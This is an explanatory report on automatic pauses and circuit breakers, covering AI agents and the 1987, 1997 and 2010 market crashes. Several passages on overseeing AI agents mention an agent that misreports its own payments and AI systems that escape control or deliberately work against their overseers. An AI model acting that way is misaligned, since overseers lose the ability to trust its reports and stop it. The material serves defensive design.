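# Circuit breakers and automatic pauses that return control of automated systems to people

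## What is an automatic pause, and how does it differ from an off switch?

An automatic pause stops or slows a running system without waiting for a person to order it. Stock exchanges automatically stop trading when prices fall too far in a day, and nuclear reactors, power grids, railways and software services have similar mechanisms. In most designs, people take over once the system has stopped, find out what went wrong and decide whether it should run again. Researchers have also proposed such pauses for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools, accounts or machines to carry out tasks with little supervision.

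The best-known automatic pause is the circuit breaker, which trips when a measured quantity crosses a preset threshold. The name comes from the switch in a household electrical panel. In a common type, a strip of two metals bends as the current heats it, and an electromagnet pulls harder as the current rises. Either one can release a latch, which lets a spring separate the contacts. A short circuit trips the breaker almost at once, while a modest overload takes longer. The breaker responds to current because many dangerous faults increase it, whatever their cause. It cannot distinguish a faulty kettle from a nail through a cable, so a person has to diagnose the fault. Most breakers will trip even if someone holds the lever in the "on" position, so a person can restore the power but cannot stop the breaker from cutting it.

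This simplicity limits the protection a breaker gives. An ordinary breaker will not save someone who touches a live wire, because the current through a human body is far below the level that trips it.

The term moved from wiring to finance after the stock market crash of October 1987. According to the CFTC's *Futures Glossary*, a reference list from the US futures regulator, its first known use for markets was in the January 1988 report of a presidential task force on the crash. The glossary entry describes coordinated trading halts or price limits that provide a "cooling-off period" during large declines within a day. (The name also belongs to something unrelated: Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, used it for a method of training language models to break off harmful answers.)

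### From trigger to restart

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers from the company bank account, normally about $40,000 a day. A circuit breaker for this agent has six stages: trigger, stop, safe state, handover, human decision and restart.

An automatic pause starts when a measurement reaches a threshold, such as $100,000 leaving the account within an hour. The measurement should come from the bank's records, since an agent that has gone wrong may also misreport what it has paid. Stephen Bigelow, an editor at the trade publisher TechTarget, similarly recommends building and running stop mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, where the agent cannot ignore or disable them.

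*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that someone has to anticipate the triggering events and specify them in advance, which will often be impossible for agents that work on their own in unfamiliar situations. The household breaker suggests a partial answer: measure a symptom that many different faults share, such as the total money leaving the account. The company then doesn't have to foresee the particular fault. But, like the shock that doesn't trip the breaker, a fraud that takes $900 a day will stay well below the threshold and never trigger a pause.

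The bank can stop the agent by refusing further payments. It is harder to reach a safe state, in which the stopped system does no further harm while people decide what to do. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how sensors, control logic and shutdown valves bring a chemical plant to a defined condition when a reading crosses a threshold or, in a common design, when power or signal is lost. Perez notes that a halted AI agent leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. If the company's agent has queued forty payments at the bank for Friday, they will go out even if the agent is no longer running. A safe state can also become harmful if the pause lasts too long. Suppliers will tolerate an afternoon's delay, but after three weeks some of them will have stopped delivering.

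In a handover, control passes from the automated system to a person. Here, someone in the finance office with the authority to act receives an alert and a record of what the agent did. No person has to be involved before that point. Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself first and then alert someone. The person who responds can let the agent resume, with or without tighter limits, or shut it down permanently.

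Designers can govern the restart in several ways. The control on many electric motors keeps the motor off after a power cut until someone switches it on again, so that it does not start unexpectedly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal for managing large numbers of AI agents that trade with one another, would have the anomaly analyzed after a halt and resume full operation once it has been classified and, if necessary, brought under control. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully explained when a stopped system may run again. This gap would matter little for house wiring, because the breaker trips again at once if the short circuit is still there, but the bill-paying agent could send out nearly another $100,000 after each careless restart.

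### Kill switches, hard limits, throttles and approvals

A kill switch is a control that a person or authority uses to shut a system off. For the bill-paying agent, it might be a red button on the finance director's screen. European trading law requires something close to this. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet gone through. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, adds that a single decision by the firm should be enough. A person with a kill switch can respond to any danger, including those for which nobody set a threshold, but the switch does nothing until someone uses it. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell and became trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none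 of them pressed the marked stop button.

Writers on AI agents do not distinguish kill switches from circuit breakers. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a "kill-switch" is a shutdown triggered by certain events, which this report would call a circuit breaker. Bigelow uses "kill switch" to cover manual buttons, circuit breakers and temporary suspensions. The important difference is whether a person or a measurement triggers the stop.

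A hard limit blocks an action before the system takes it. If the company caps single payments at $10,000, a payment of $12,000 fails and the agent carries on with the next bill. The same EU regulation requires trading firms to apply such limits to every order, with maximum values, maximum volumes and "price collars" that block orders outside a set price range. A firm may still submit a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, once its risk managers have checked it and a designated individual has authorised it.

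Throttling limits how fast a system can act. The company might allow one payment every three minutes, or the trading firm might face a cap on how many messages it can send to an exchange. For AI agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends caps on resource use, the rate of calls to outside software, and the number of sub-agents, which are helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task. These caps limit the damage if sub-agents keep running after the main agent has stopped.

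A throttle doesn't stop a system, but it limits how fast losses can build up. With a cap of $10,000 per payment and one payment every three minutes, a malfunctioning agent can lose the company money at a rate of up to $200,000 an hour. If each payment is for the full $10,000, the tenth would trip the $100,000 breaker 27 minutes after the first. Without the throttle, the same ten payments might go out within a second, too fast for anyone to press the red button.

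Throttles and circuit breakers overlap in practice. A standing speed limit has no trigger and hands nothing over to anyone, but one that takes effect only when a threshold is crossed is a mild form of automatic pause. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, the mildest response to a crossed threshold is to slow particular agents down or raise their transaction costs, and the most severe is to pause all non-essential activity. A European Commission regulation requires an "execution throttle" that works as a circuit breaker with a human restart. It disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions until a designated staff member re-enables it.

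The remaining alternative is prior human approval, in which the agent prepares each payment and a person approves or rejects it. Only approval has a person review the first bad payment before it goes out, whereas a circuit breaker lets through everything below its threshold. But reviewing every payment takes a lot of attention, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve every step as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of action. Trying to do so may also make the approvals worthless, because it can lead to what *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes as "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" by reflex.

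The usual remedy is to ask for approval less often. The same framework sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Its rules forbid some actions, allow others automatically, and send the rest to a person. At the company, the electricity bill might go through without review, while a first transfer to a new foreign account would wait for a signature. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds reviews that begin when the software coordinating the agents detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. These reviews work much like a circuit breaker, because a measurement triggers the call for a person.

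None of these mechanisms replaces the others, and exchanges run several at once. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have separate arrangements for managing volatility, for checking orders, for their members' kill switches and for suspending a member's access.

### The market terms

Much of the evidence about automatic pauses comes from financial markets, which have used them publicly for decades. Readers need a few terms to understand it.

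An order is an instruction to buy or sell. As the US Securities and Exchange Commission's page *Types of Orders* explains, a market order goes through immediately at whatever price is available, while a limit order goes through only at a stated price or better. Limit orders that have not been matched wait in the order book, the exchange's list of current offers to buy and sell. In most order books, orders at the best price are filled first, and orders at the same price are filled in the order they arrived, according to *Orders and the order book*, an explainer from the trading firm Optiver.

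Liquidity is the capacity of a market to absorb trades without much change in price. Suppose the order book for a share holds three offers to buy, each for 100 shares, at $50.00, $49.90 and $49.00. A market order to sell 300 shares uses up all three, and the last 100 sell at $49.00. The price has dropped 2 percent although nothing about the company has changed. If there had been offers to buy thousands of shares at $50.00, the price would not have moved. Much of a market's liquidity comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the small difference between their two prices. When they withdraw, liquidity falls quickly.

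A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now. Futures also exist on stock indexes, which track the combined price of many shares, and the two sides settle these contracts in cash. If the futures become cheaper than the shares, traders can buy the futures and sell the shares to profit from the difference. This trade, called index arbitrage, spreads a fall in the futures market to the stock market. It usually involves program trading, the purchase or sale of many stocks together, now with the help of computers.

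Futures traders put down a deposit, called margin. When losses reduce it too far, the broker issues a margin call, a demand for more money, and may close the position of a trader who does not pay. In a falling market, closing these positions adds to the selling. So do stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. One round of sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, and the CFTC warns in its glossary that this cascade may cause a very large price move if no safety mechanism prevents it.

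### Breaking a loop and buying time

A cascade of stop-loss orders is a feedback loop in which each sale triggers the next, and it can run without anyone making a decision. A pause can interrupt such a loop and give people time to decide what to do, but it may do only one of these.

The bill-paying agent can get into a loop too. Suppose a supplier also uses an agent, which sends a reminder if it doesn't receive confirmation of payment within two seconds. The company's agent treats each reminder as a new bill and pays it. The extra payments delay the confirmations, which triggers more reminders. A ten-second hold on payments gives the late confirmations time to arrive. The supplier's agent then withdraws its reminders, and the loop ends before anyone in the finance office has opened the alert. The company will still want to recover the duplicate payments made before the hold.

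Now suppose a forger has sent the company a convincing notice of new bank details for the supplier. There is no loop to break, so after a ten-second pause the agent would go on paying the forger. Somebody has to ring the supplier. The pause is useful only if it lasts longer than the decision time, which is the time people need to notice a problem, understand it, obtain authority and act. In this case, that might be an afternoon.

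An automatic pause can be very short. In the flash crash of 2010, an automatic halt stopped trading in one stock-index futures contract for five seconds, after which selling pressure eased and prices steadied, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official findings. Five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate a crash, so if the halt helped, it did so by interrupting the trading itself.

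A related distinction is central to the plan in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) for emergencies in which AI systems escape human control. Some of these emergencies would be accidents, such as many agents competing for the same resources faster than anyone can follow. Breaking the connection between the systems ends this kind of emergency, so Gruetzemacher assigns it to circuit breakers that work automatically and reset quickly. In other emergencies, an AI system would deliberately work against its overseers and adapt to what they do, and for these the plan relies on escalating measures that people authorise. Gruetzemacher does not test either remedy and allows that real cases may overlap. Still, the distinction shows that a quick reset assumes the stop has removed the cause. If the cause is still there, as with the forger, the problem returns when the pause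 is lifted.

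## Why did exchanges introduce trading halts after the 1987 crash?

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash it had fallen 12.8 percent. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had no circuit breaker at the time, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) had none for its futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 stocks. Much of the day's selling came from a feedback loop in which large institutions followed formulas that required them to sell when prices fell, and their sales pushed prices down further.

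### How a bad week became a crash

The fullest account comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up that week under the investment banker Nicholas Brady. It traced the start of the decline to ordinary bad news. On Wednesday 14 October the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits that had helped finance corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the Dow had lost more than 250 points, about 10 percent.

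These losses set off sales under a strategy called portfolio insurance, which pension funds and other institutions used to protect themselves in a falling market. A computer model calculated how much of a portfolio should be in stocks and how much in cash at each market level, so that a fund sold stocks as prices fell and bought them as prices rose. Under a typical model, a fund had to sell more than 20 percent of its portfolio after a 10 percent fall in the market. Institutions managed between $60 billion and $90 billion of stock this way. The task force estimated that by Friday evening the funds already needed to have sold at least $12 billion under their models but had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see that more sales were coming and sold ahead of them, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

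Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, which were quicker and cheaper to trade than shares. On Monday morning their sales pushed the futures price down in Chicago. Index arbitrageurs then spread the decline to New York by selling shares, mostly through DOT, the NYSE's automated order system.

For the first hour, arbitrageurs were also working from stale prices. The NYSE assigned each stock to a specialist, a dealer with a duty to keep trading in it orderly, and many specialists had so many sell orders that they could not open their stocks on time. The published index still used Friday's closing prices for those stocks, so it was much too high, and futures appeared to trade at a record discount to it. Arbitrageurs sold shares at whatever price they could get, intending to buy futures afterwards. When the stocks finally opened far below Friday's prices, the arbitrageurs realised that they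 had sold for less than they expected. From about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures, which lifted both markets for roughly an hour.

Selling by portfolio insurers then overwhelmed the rally. Between 11:40 a.m. and 2:00 p.m. the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950, and portfolio insurers accounted for about 41 percent of futures trading, excluding trades by the futures exchange's market makers. One institution sold shares directly in 13 batches of almost $100 million each. The last 100 points of the fall came after reports that the NYSE might close.

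By then the order system was failing. Brokers entered orders for 396 million shares into DOT that day, and the mechanical printers that delivered them to the trading floor could not keep up. Market orders went through at prices far from those customers had seen, and some limit orders arrived after the price had already passed them. After about 2:00 p.m. arbitrageurs held back because they could not rely on DOT. Their trades had been bringing the selling to New York, but they had also been supporting the futures market, which dropped well below the price of the shares without their buying. The gap frightened off potential buyers of shares, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter.

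The task force judged that the financial system came closer to breakdown on Tuesday than on Monday. S&P 500 futures opened strongly, then fell 27 percent between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. Banks became reluctant to lend, and false rumours spread that clearinghouses, which guarantee trades, were failing. Chicago's options exchange suspended trading at 11:45 under a rule that required at least 80 percent of the stocks in its index to be open. The CME stopped futures trading at 12:15.

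While futures were closed, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. After futures reopened just after 1:00, it lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt had kept most portfolio insurers out of the market, but it had not reduced the amount they had to sell under their models. Prices began a lasting recovery only around 2:00, when a series of large companies announced plans to buy back their own shares.

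### The case for planned halts

The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms argued that the markets already had circuit breakers in October, but that they were bad ones. DOT had clogged, and trading had stopped in 175 NYSE stocks during Tuesday. The automated systems for small orders in Nasdaq stocks shut themselves off when quoted prices became inconsistent, and on average they could not trade the 50 leading stocks for 43 percent of Monday. Markets can absorb only so much one-sided selling, so trading will stop somewhere if prices fall violently enough. The task force preferred halts that exchanges had designed and coordinated beforehand to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

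The Brady Report predicted three benefits from planned halts. First, firms would have time to settle their debts and check that others were solvent. On the Tuesday after the crash, two large firms had waited until after 3:00 p.m. for $1.5 billion that a clearinghouse owed them. Second, investors would have time to think, and exchanges could publish the imbalance between buy and sell orders to attract bargain hunters. Third, halts might change how people behaved before a crisis. Portfolio insurance depended on an "illusion of liquidity", the belief that a fund could always sell enormous amounts quickly. Funds would find this harder to believe if they knew trading would stop in a steep fall.

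The task force acknowledged the main objection, that a halt may disrupt investors' hedges and trap those who want to get out, but answered that some kind of halt was inevitable anyway. That argument is persuasive for a fall like the one in 1987, but it does not justify stopping trading in a smaller one. The Treasury official Gould (1988) made this point in testimony that June, warning that markets had to be able to move to new price levels and that narrow limits causing frequent shutdowns would do more harm than good. According to the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998), other studies of the crash raised a similar concern that, except in extreme cases, price limits interfere with price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what buyers and sellers think a share is worth. Someone who cannot sell during a halt still bears the risk and has no current price by which to judge it.

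The task force also insisted that stocks, futures and options were in effect one market, so a halt in one had to apply to the others. It did not propose any thresholds. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, later wrote that it had suggested thresholds in May 1988. Trading would halt for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400. These falls were then equal to about 12 and 20 percent, and the group expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near those percentages.

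### Rules 80A and 80B

The NYSE first acted to limit index arbitrage. On 14 January 1988, six days after the task force delivered its report, the exchange asked its members not to use its automated systems for index arbitrage on days when the Dow moved 75 points. It soon lowered the figure to 50 points (about 2.5 percent), and in April the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a compulsory version as Rule 80A. This was an odd lesson to draw from the crash, because the task force had just explained how arbitrageurs' loss of access to DOT had helped send futures into free fall.

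In 1990 the exchange replaced the ban with a milder restriction, usually called the collar. After the Dow fell 50 points, arbitrageurs could still sell S&P 500 shares, but only when a share's last price change had been upward. After it rose 50 points, they could buy a share only when its last price change had been downward.

The exchange had added the "sidecar" to Rule 80A in October 1988. If S&P 500 futures fell 12 points, which was between 4 and 5 percent at the time, program trading orders for the shares in that index went into a separate electronic file for five minutes. The system matched buy orders with sell orders and reported any imbalance to the specialist. If the imbalance in a stock was large enough to require a significant price change, the specialist had to halt trading in that stock and publish indications of the likely price before reopening it. Everyone else could keep trading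 in the meantime, so the sidecar slowed program trading without halting the whole market.

Rule 80B, also from October 1988, stopped the whole market for one hour after a 250-point fall and two hours after a 400-point fall, which were the Working Group's figures. The SEC stressed that these halts were not meant to keep prices from reaching new levels. The CME introduced halts of the same lengths but triggered them by falls in its own S&P 500 futures. Despite the advice to coordinate, the two exchanges could therefore stop at different times if one index fell faster than the other, as the Chicago Fed pointed out.

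### The halts of 27 October 1997

Rule 80B first stopped trading nine years later. By then the exchanges had halved the length of the halts, to 30 minutes and one hour, and raised the thresholds to falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow. On Monday 27 October 1997, after steep falls in Asian markets, American shares declined through the day. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the 350-point threshold, then recovered about 70 points. It reached the threshold at 2:36, and trading in stocks, options and index futures stopped for half an hour.

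Trading resumed at 3:06. The Dow lost another 200 points and reached the 550-point threshold at 3:30. The hour-long halt would have run past the normal 4:00 close, so the market shut for the day, down 7.2 percent. On Tuesday morning the Dow fell another 188 points before rallying to finish 337 points up.

For *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), SEC staff reconstructed the trading and interviewed the most active firms. They concluded that the 350-point threshold was much too low. It was a fall of 4.54 percent, and the Dow had fallen at least that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. No firm reported panic selling by its customers or a shortage of cash, and most traders waited for the halt to end. The staff considered the halt harmless but of little use. They were more critical of the early close, which they thought unnecessary. One firm lost more than $1 million because it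 could not close out an options position, and the staff warned of much larger losses if the same thing happened on a day when many options expired.

The staff also looked for a magnet effect, the tendency of prices to move faster towards a halt threshold because traders fear being locked in. Shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.01 percent a minute in the morning, 0.03 percent in the early afternoon and 0.10 percent between the two halts. Almost every firm said that the market's approach to the 550-point threshold had pulled prices down, and some selling seems to have moved to futures because traders could complete it faster there.

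Even so, the SEC staff would not say definitively that the threshold had caused the faster decline. The decline did not speed up steadily as prices approached the threshold, and it even slowed just before 3:30. One afternoon of trading was too little evidence to separate the fear of an early close from the other reasons people had to sell. The 100-point drop in 1987 that followed reports of a possible NYSE closure is ambiguous in the same way.

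Firms that traded with quantitative models gave the staff a different account. They said the approaching thresholds had not increased their selling, because their models did not factor in a possible halt and nobody could change them to do so that afternoon. If so, any rush to sell before the halt came from other traders.

Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, tested whether a pause would bring buyers back, as hoped. They used NYSE records to reconstruct the order books of 100 stocks before, during and after the 2:36 halt. During the halt, traders who used limit orders mostly did nothing or cancelled their orders, and more of them cancelled orders than placed new ones. The cancelled orders were generally further from the current price than the new ones, so the order book thinned most at prices that the market would reach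 only after a large move. The book stayed thinner for the rest of the trading day.

This is some evidence against the task force's argument about bargain hunters, but it comes from one halt on a day when, by most accounts, a halt was unnecessary. The largest withdrawal Goldstein and Kavajecz found came on Tuesday, when limit-order traders were slow to replace orders that had expired overnight.

### From points to percentages

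The halts of 1997 came so early because share prices had multiplied while the exchanges had barely moved their thresholds. A fall of 250 points was 12 percent of the Dow in 1988 but only 4.5 percent by July 1996. On 27 October 1997, a 12 percent fall would have been about 926 points. The quarterly reviews that the Working Group had expected produced no change in the thresholds before 1997. Any trigger set in fixed units has this weakness when what it measures keeps growing. If the company with the bill-paying agent tripled in size and kept its $100,000 threshold, the breaker would start tripping on ordinary days.

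The collar's 50-point trigger was even more out of date, because the exchange had never adjusted it. By 1997 a 50-point move was well under 1 percent of the index. The Chicago Fed counted about 130 uses of the collar from 1990 to 1995 and about 310 in 1997 alone, more than one per trading day. It proposed a more direct test of market strain, which would halt trading when a certain share of NYSE stocks had stopped trading, much as the options exchange had done in 1987. The exchanges continued to base halts on price falls but switched from points to percentages.

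| Adopted | Index | Fall that stops trading | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (12% and 19% at the time) | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| 1996 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (4.5% and 7%) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points (4.5% and 7.1% on 27 October) | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | Up to 1 hour; up to 2 hours or the rest of the day; the rest of the day |
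| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; the rest of the day |

Under the 1998 rules, the NYSE converted the percentages into points at the start of each quarter. The length of a halt depended on the time of day, to make a normal close more likely. A 10 percent fall before 2:00 p.m. stopped trading for an hour, and one between 2:00 and 2:30 stopped it for half an hour. A 10 percent fall after 2:30 did not trigger a halt.

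The sidecar could have been fixed the same way. Instead, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets pressed the NYSE to consider abolishing it. The NYSE had kept the trigger at 12 points even when the CME raised its own matching limit to 15 and then 25, and share prices had risen so much that by early 1998, 12 points was little more than 1 percent. The sidecar came into effect 37 times in 1997, and it had never uncovered an imbalance large enough to halt a stock. That record is little guide to what it might do in a crash, since by then it was mostly operating on unremarkable days. But the exchange could now handle five times the trading volume of October 1987, which weakened the original case for holding program orders back.

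The Working Group also doubted that it made sense to restrict index arbitrage, the trade that keeps share and futures prices in line. It reviewed four studies of the collar and found no strong evidence in its favour. One study estimated that the collar cut index arbitrage by as much as two-thirds and slowed the adjustment of prices between the two markets. In February 1999 the SEC approved the end of the sidecar (*Commission Approves Changes to NYSE Rule 80A ("Collar Rule")*, 1999), although South Korea's exchange still uses a device of the same name. The collar survived with a 2 percent trigger, initially 180 points (Cboe, 1999). The NYSE later decided to drop the collar too, having concluded that it neither restrained nor increased volatility (Finextra, *NYSE drops curbs on program trading*).

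The exchanges adopted the current market-wide thresholds as a pilot in 2012. The NYSE described them and proposed making them permanent in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021). A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends the day's trading. Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day.

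These thresholds are lower than those of 1998, and 7 percent is close to the October 1997 decline that regulators considered too ordinary to justify closing the market. The halts are much shorter, however, and a fall of 7 or 13 percent does not halt trading from 3:25 p.m. onwards. The 1997 decline reached 7 percent at 3:30 p.m., so under these rules the market would have stayed open until its normal close.

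## What did the 2010 flash crash show about pausing machines?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell more than 5 percent in about five minutes and recovered most of the loss within the next ten. The market-wide halts that exchanges adopted after 1987 were not triggered, but two narrower pauses were. The CME stopped trading in its main stock-index future for five seconds, and the futures price began to rise immediately afterwards. The NYSE slowed trading in about a thousand stocks while other exchanges carried on, and people in the industry disagreed about whether this had made the crash worse.

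### A large sale in a thin market

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts that day. By 2:00 p.m. the Dow had lost 161 points, or 1.5 percent. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which staff at the two market regulators wrote within two weeks of the crash, calls this decline significant but not extraordinary.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is the CME's electronic future on the S&P 500. A computer program placed the orders. It was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the regulators' final report of September 2010, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

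A volume rule like this normally keeps a seller from swamping the market. If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in the last minute, the program sells about 900 in the next. But the rule works only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. Volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program then sells faster even though no new buyers have arrived.

Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds and avoid holding much. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts from the exchange's records. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could absorb a sale of 75,000. Index arbitrageurs also bought futures and sold stocks against them, which spread the selling to the stock market.

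Meanwhile, the fast traders were selling to one another. According to the final report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, almost half of all trading in the E-mini, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

These firms' computers do not seem to have malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the firms' second-by-second purchases with price changes and found the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. Shortly before the pause, the firms sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped sharply as they did so. Their usual way of trading, which was harmless on an ordinary afternoon, added to the fall once the other buyers had gone.

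By 2:45:28 the mutual fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The order book then had buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

### Five seconds without trades

At that moment a CME safeguard called Stop Logic paused the E-mini. Unlike most circuit breakers, which respond after a price has fallen, Stop Logic responds to a fall that is about to happen. The exchange's computer holds traders' stop-loss orders, so it can calculate whether the latest trade would set off a chain of them and how far the chain would move the price. If the chain would move the E-mini more than six index points, about 0.6 percent at the time, trading stopped.

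During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. It then restarted the market with the kind of auction that opens each trading day, which sets a single starting price from all the waiting orders. The CFTC and SEC staff note that the CME originally built Stop Logic for quiet overnight trading in contracts with distant expiry dates. Stop Logic had paused the E-mini several times during the 2008 financial crisis.

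Trading resumed at 2:45:33. The price had bottomed out at 1,056, and it reached 1,096 by 2:50 and 1,118 by 2:53.

The five-second pause was too short for people to investigate, so any decisions came from software. The pause held back the chain of stop-loss orders and let buy orders collect in an almost empty order book. The auction could then match these with sell orders all at once. In continuous trading, each sale would have gone through at whatever low price the next buyer was offering.

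The timing suggests that the pause helped, since the price had been falling for several minutes and turned just as trading stopped. The mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, and it sold more than half of its contracts after the pause, while the price was rising. The recovery therefore did not depend on the fund leaving the market. Buyers came back while it was still selling, as Stop Logic's designers would have hoped.

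But bargain hunters might have returned at that price even without the pause. According to the official account, prices steadied when trading resumed and then recovered, but that sequence doesn't prove the pause caused the recovery, and we can't observe what would have happened on 6 May without it. Stop Logic probably prevented some further fall in the futures price, but nobody knows how large that fall would have been or how long the recovery would have taken without the pause.

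### The collapse in individual shares

The pause did much less for shares. All 30 companies in the Dow hit their lowest price after it had begun, the first of them one second later and the last two and a half minutes later. The price of most shares fell by roughly as much as the index, but about 200 securities lost almost their entire value for a moment. Some did so when futures had already recovered:

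| Time | Security | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| 2:46:06 | 3M | $67.98, or 18% below its price at 2:40 |
| 2:47:15 | Procter & Gamble | $39.37, or 36% below its price at 2:40 |
| 2:47:28 | iShares Russell 1000 Growth fund | $0.0001 |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture | $0.01 |
| 2:55:32 | Vanguard Total Stock Market fund | $0.15 |
| 2:58:14 | iShares MSCI EAFE Growth fund | $0.0001 |

Shares in Accenture, a large consulting company, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Market makers had to quote a price at which they would buy, and some met this duty with a "stub quote", a placeholder so low that they never expected anyone to trade at it. When the real buy orders ran out, market orders to sell went through at these placeholder prices. Many of the sellers were ordinary investors whose stop-loss orders had turned into market orders. CME rules already prevented this in futures by letting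 a stop order sell only down to a set limit.

Buyers had disappeared partly because of another set of automatic pauses. The regulators' final report found that many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved past preset limits, so that staff could check the data and the firm's risks. This was sensible for each firm, but across the market it meant that buyers left while sellers' orders kept arriving. Unlike a pause on an exchange, which stops buying and selling together, a pause inside one firm removes only that firm's orders.

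Some observers thought that the futures pause did similar harm. *"Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010* (2011) argues that it broke the link between futures and shares for five seconds, even though the two markets were supposed to be coordinated. The pause did prevent traders from using the E-mini to hedge share purchases. But the worst share prices came minutes after the E-mini reopened, so the pause cannot be the main reason for them.

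### Was the mutual fund to blame?

The main dispute over the official account is whether the mutual fund's order triggered the crash, as regulators said. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) identifies the company as Waddell & Reed and lists several other suspects.

The researchers Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's trades and found that about half of its orders were market orders, which sell directly to waiting buyers. This weakens the argument by Nanex, a company that sells market data, that the program only posted offers and let others come to it. If Nanex were right, the program would be hard to blame for using up the buy orders. Even so, the program accounted for only about 9 percent of trading while it ran, and it needed a fragile market to start a fall or worsen one.

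Support for the official account is also less independent than it looks. Kirilenko and colleagues broadly agree with it, but the regulators had drawn on an early version of the group's paper, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

In 2015 American authorities named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London. They charged him with spoofing, which farmdoc daily (2015) describes as placing orders one does not intend to carry out in order to mislead other traders. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing. The economist Eric Aldrich, the astrophysicist Gregory Laughlin and Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, reconstructed the crash millisecond by millisecond and concluded that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused it (Fortune, 2016). According to FindKnowDo's summary of their paper, *Academics Deconstruct the Flash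 Crash of 2010*, they blamed the state of the market combined with a large sell order placed in a particularly disruptive way, much as the regulators had.

Stop Logic paused trading because it detected a thin order book and a pending chain of sales, and it would have done so no matter who had caused them.

### Slow mode on a single exchange

The E-mini trades only on the CME, so a pause there stops all trading in it. American shares, however, trade on many exchanges at once. In 2010 the NYSE had a safeguard called a liquidity replenishment point, known in the industry as slow mode. When a stock's price moved far enough, the NYSE briefly switched that stock from automatic trading to a manual auction so that more buyers or sellers could come in. The NYSE still displayed a price, but nobody could trade at it immediately, and other exchanges and brokers' software could bypass that price.

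Slow mode affected more than 200 stocks between 2:00 and 2:30 p.m. and about 1,000 in the following half-hour. Critics said that it removed buyers from the market when they were most needed. The NYSE held many of the orders to buy its stocks. When trading software could not reach those orders immediately, it sent its sell orders to other exchanges, which had fewer buy orders and only stub quotes at the lowest prices. Defenders replied that slow mode had worked as intended by gathering buy orders that absorbed some of the selling. They could point out that none of the thousands of trades that exchanges later cancelled for their absurd prices had taken place on the NYSE.

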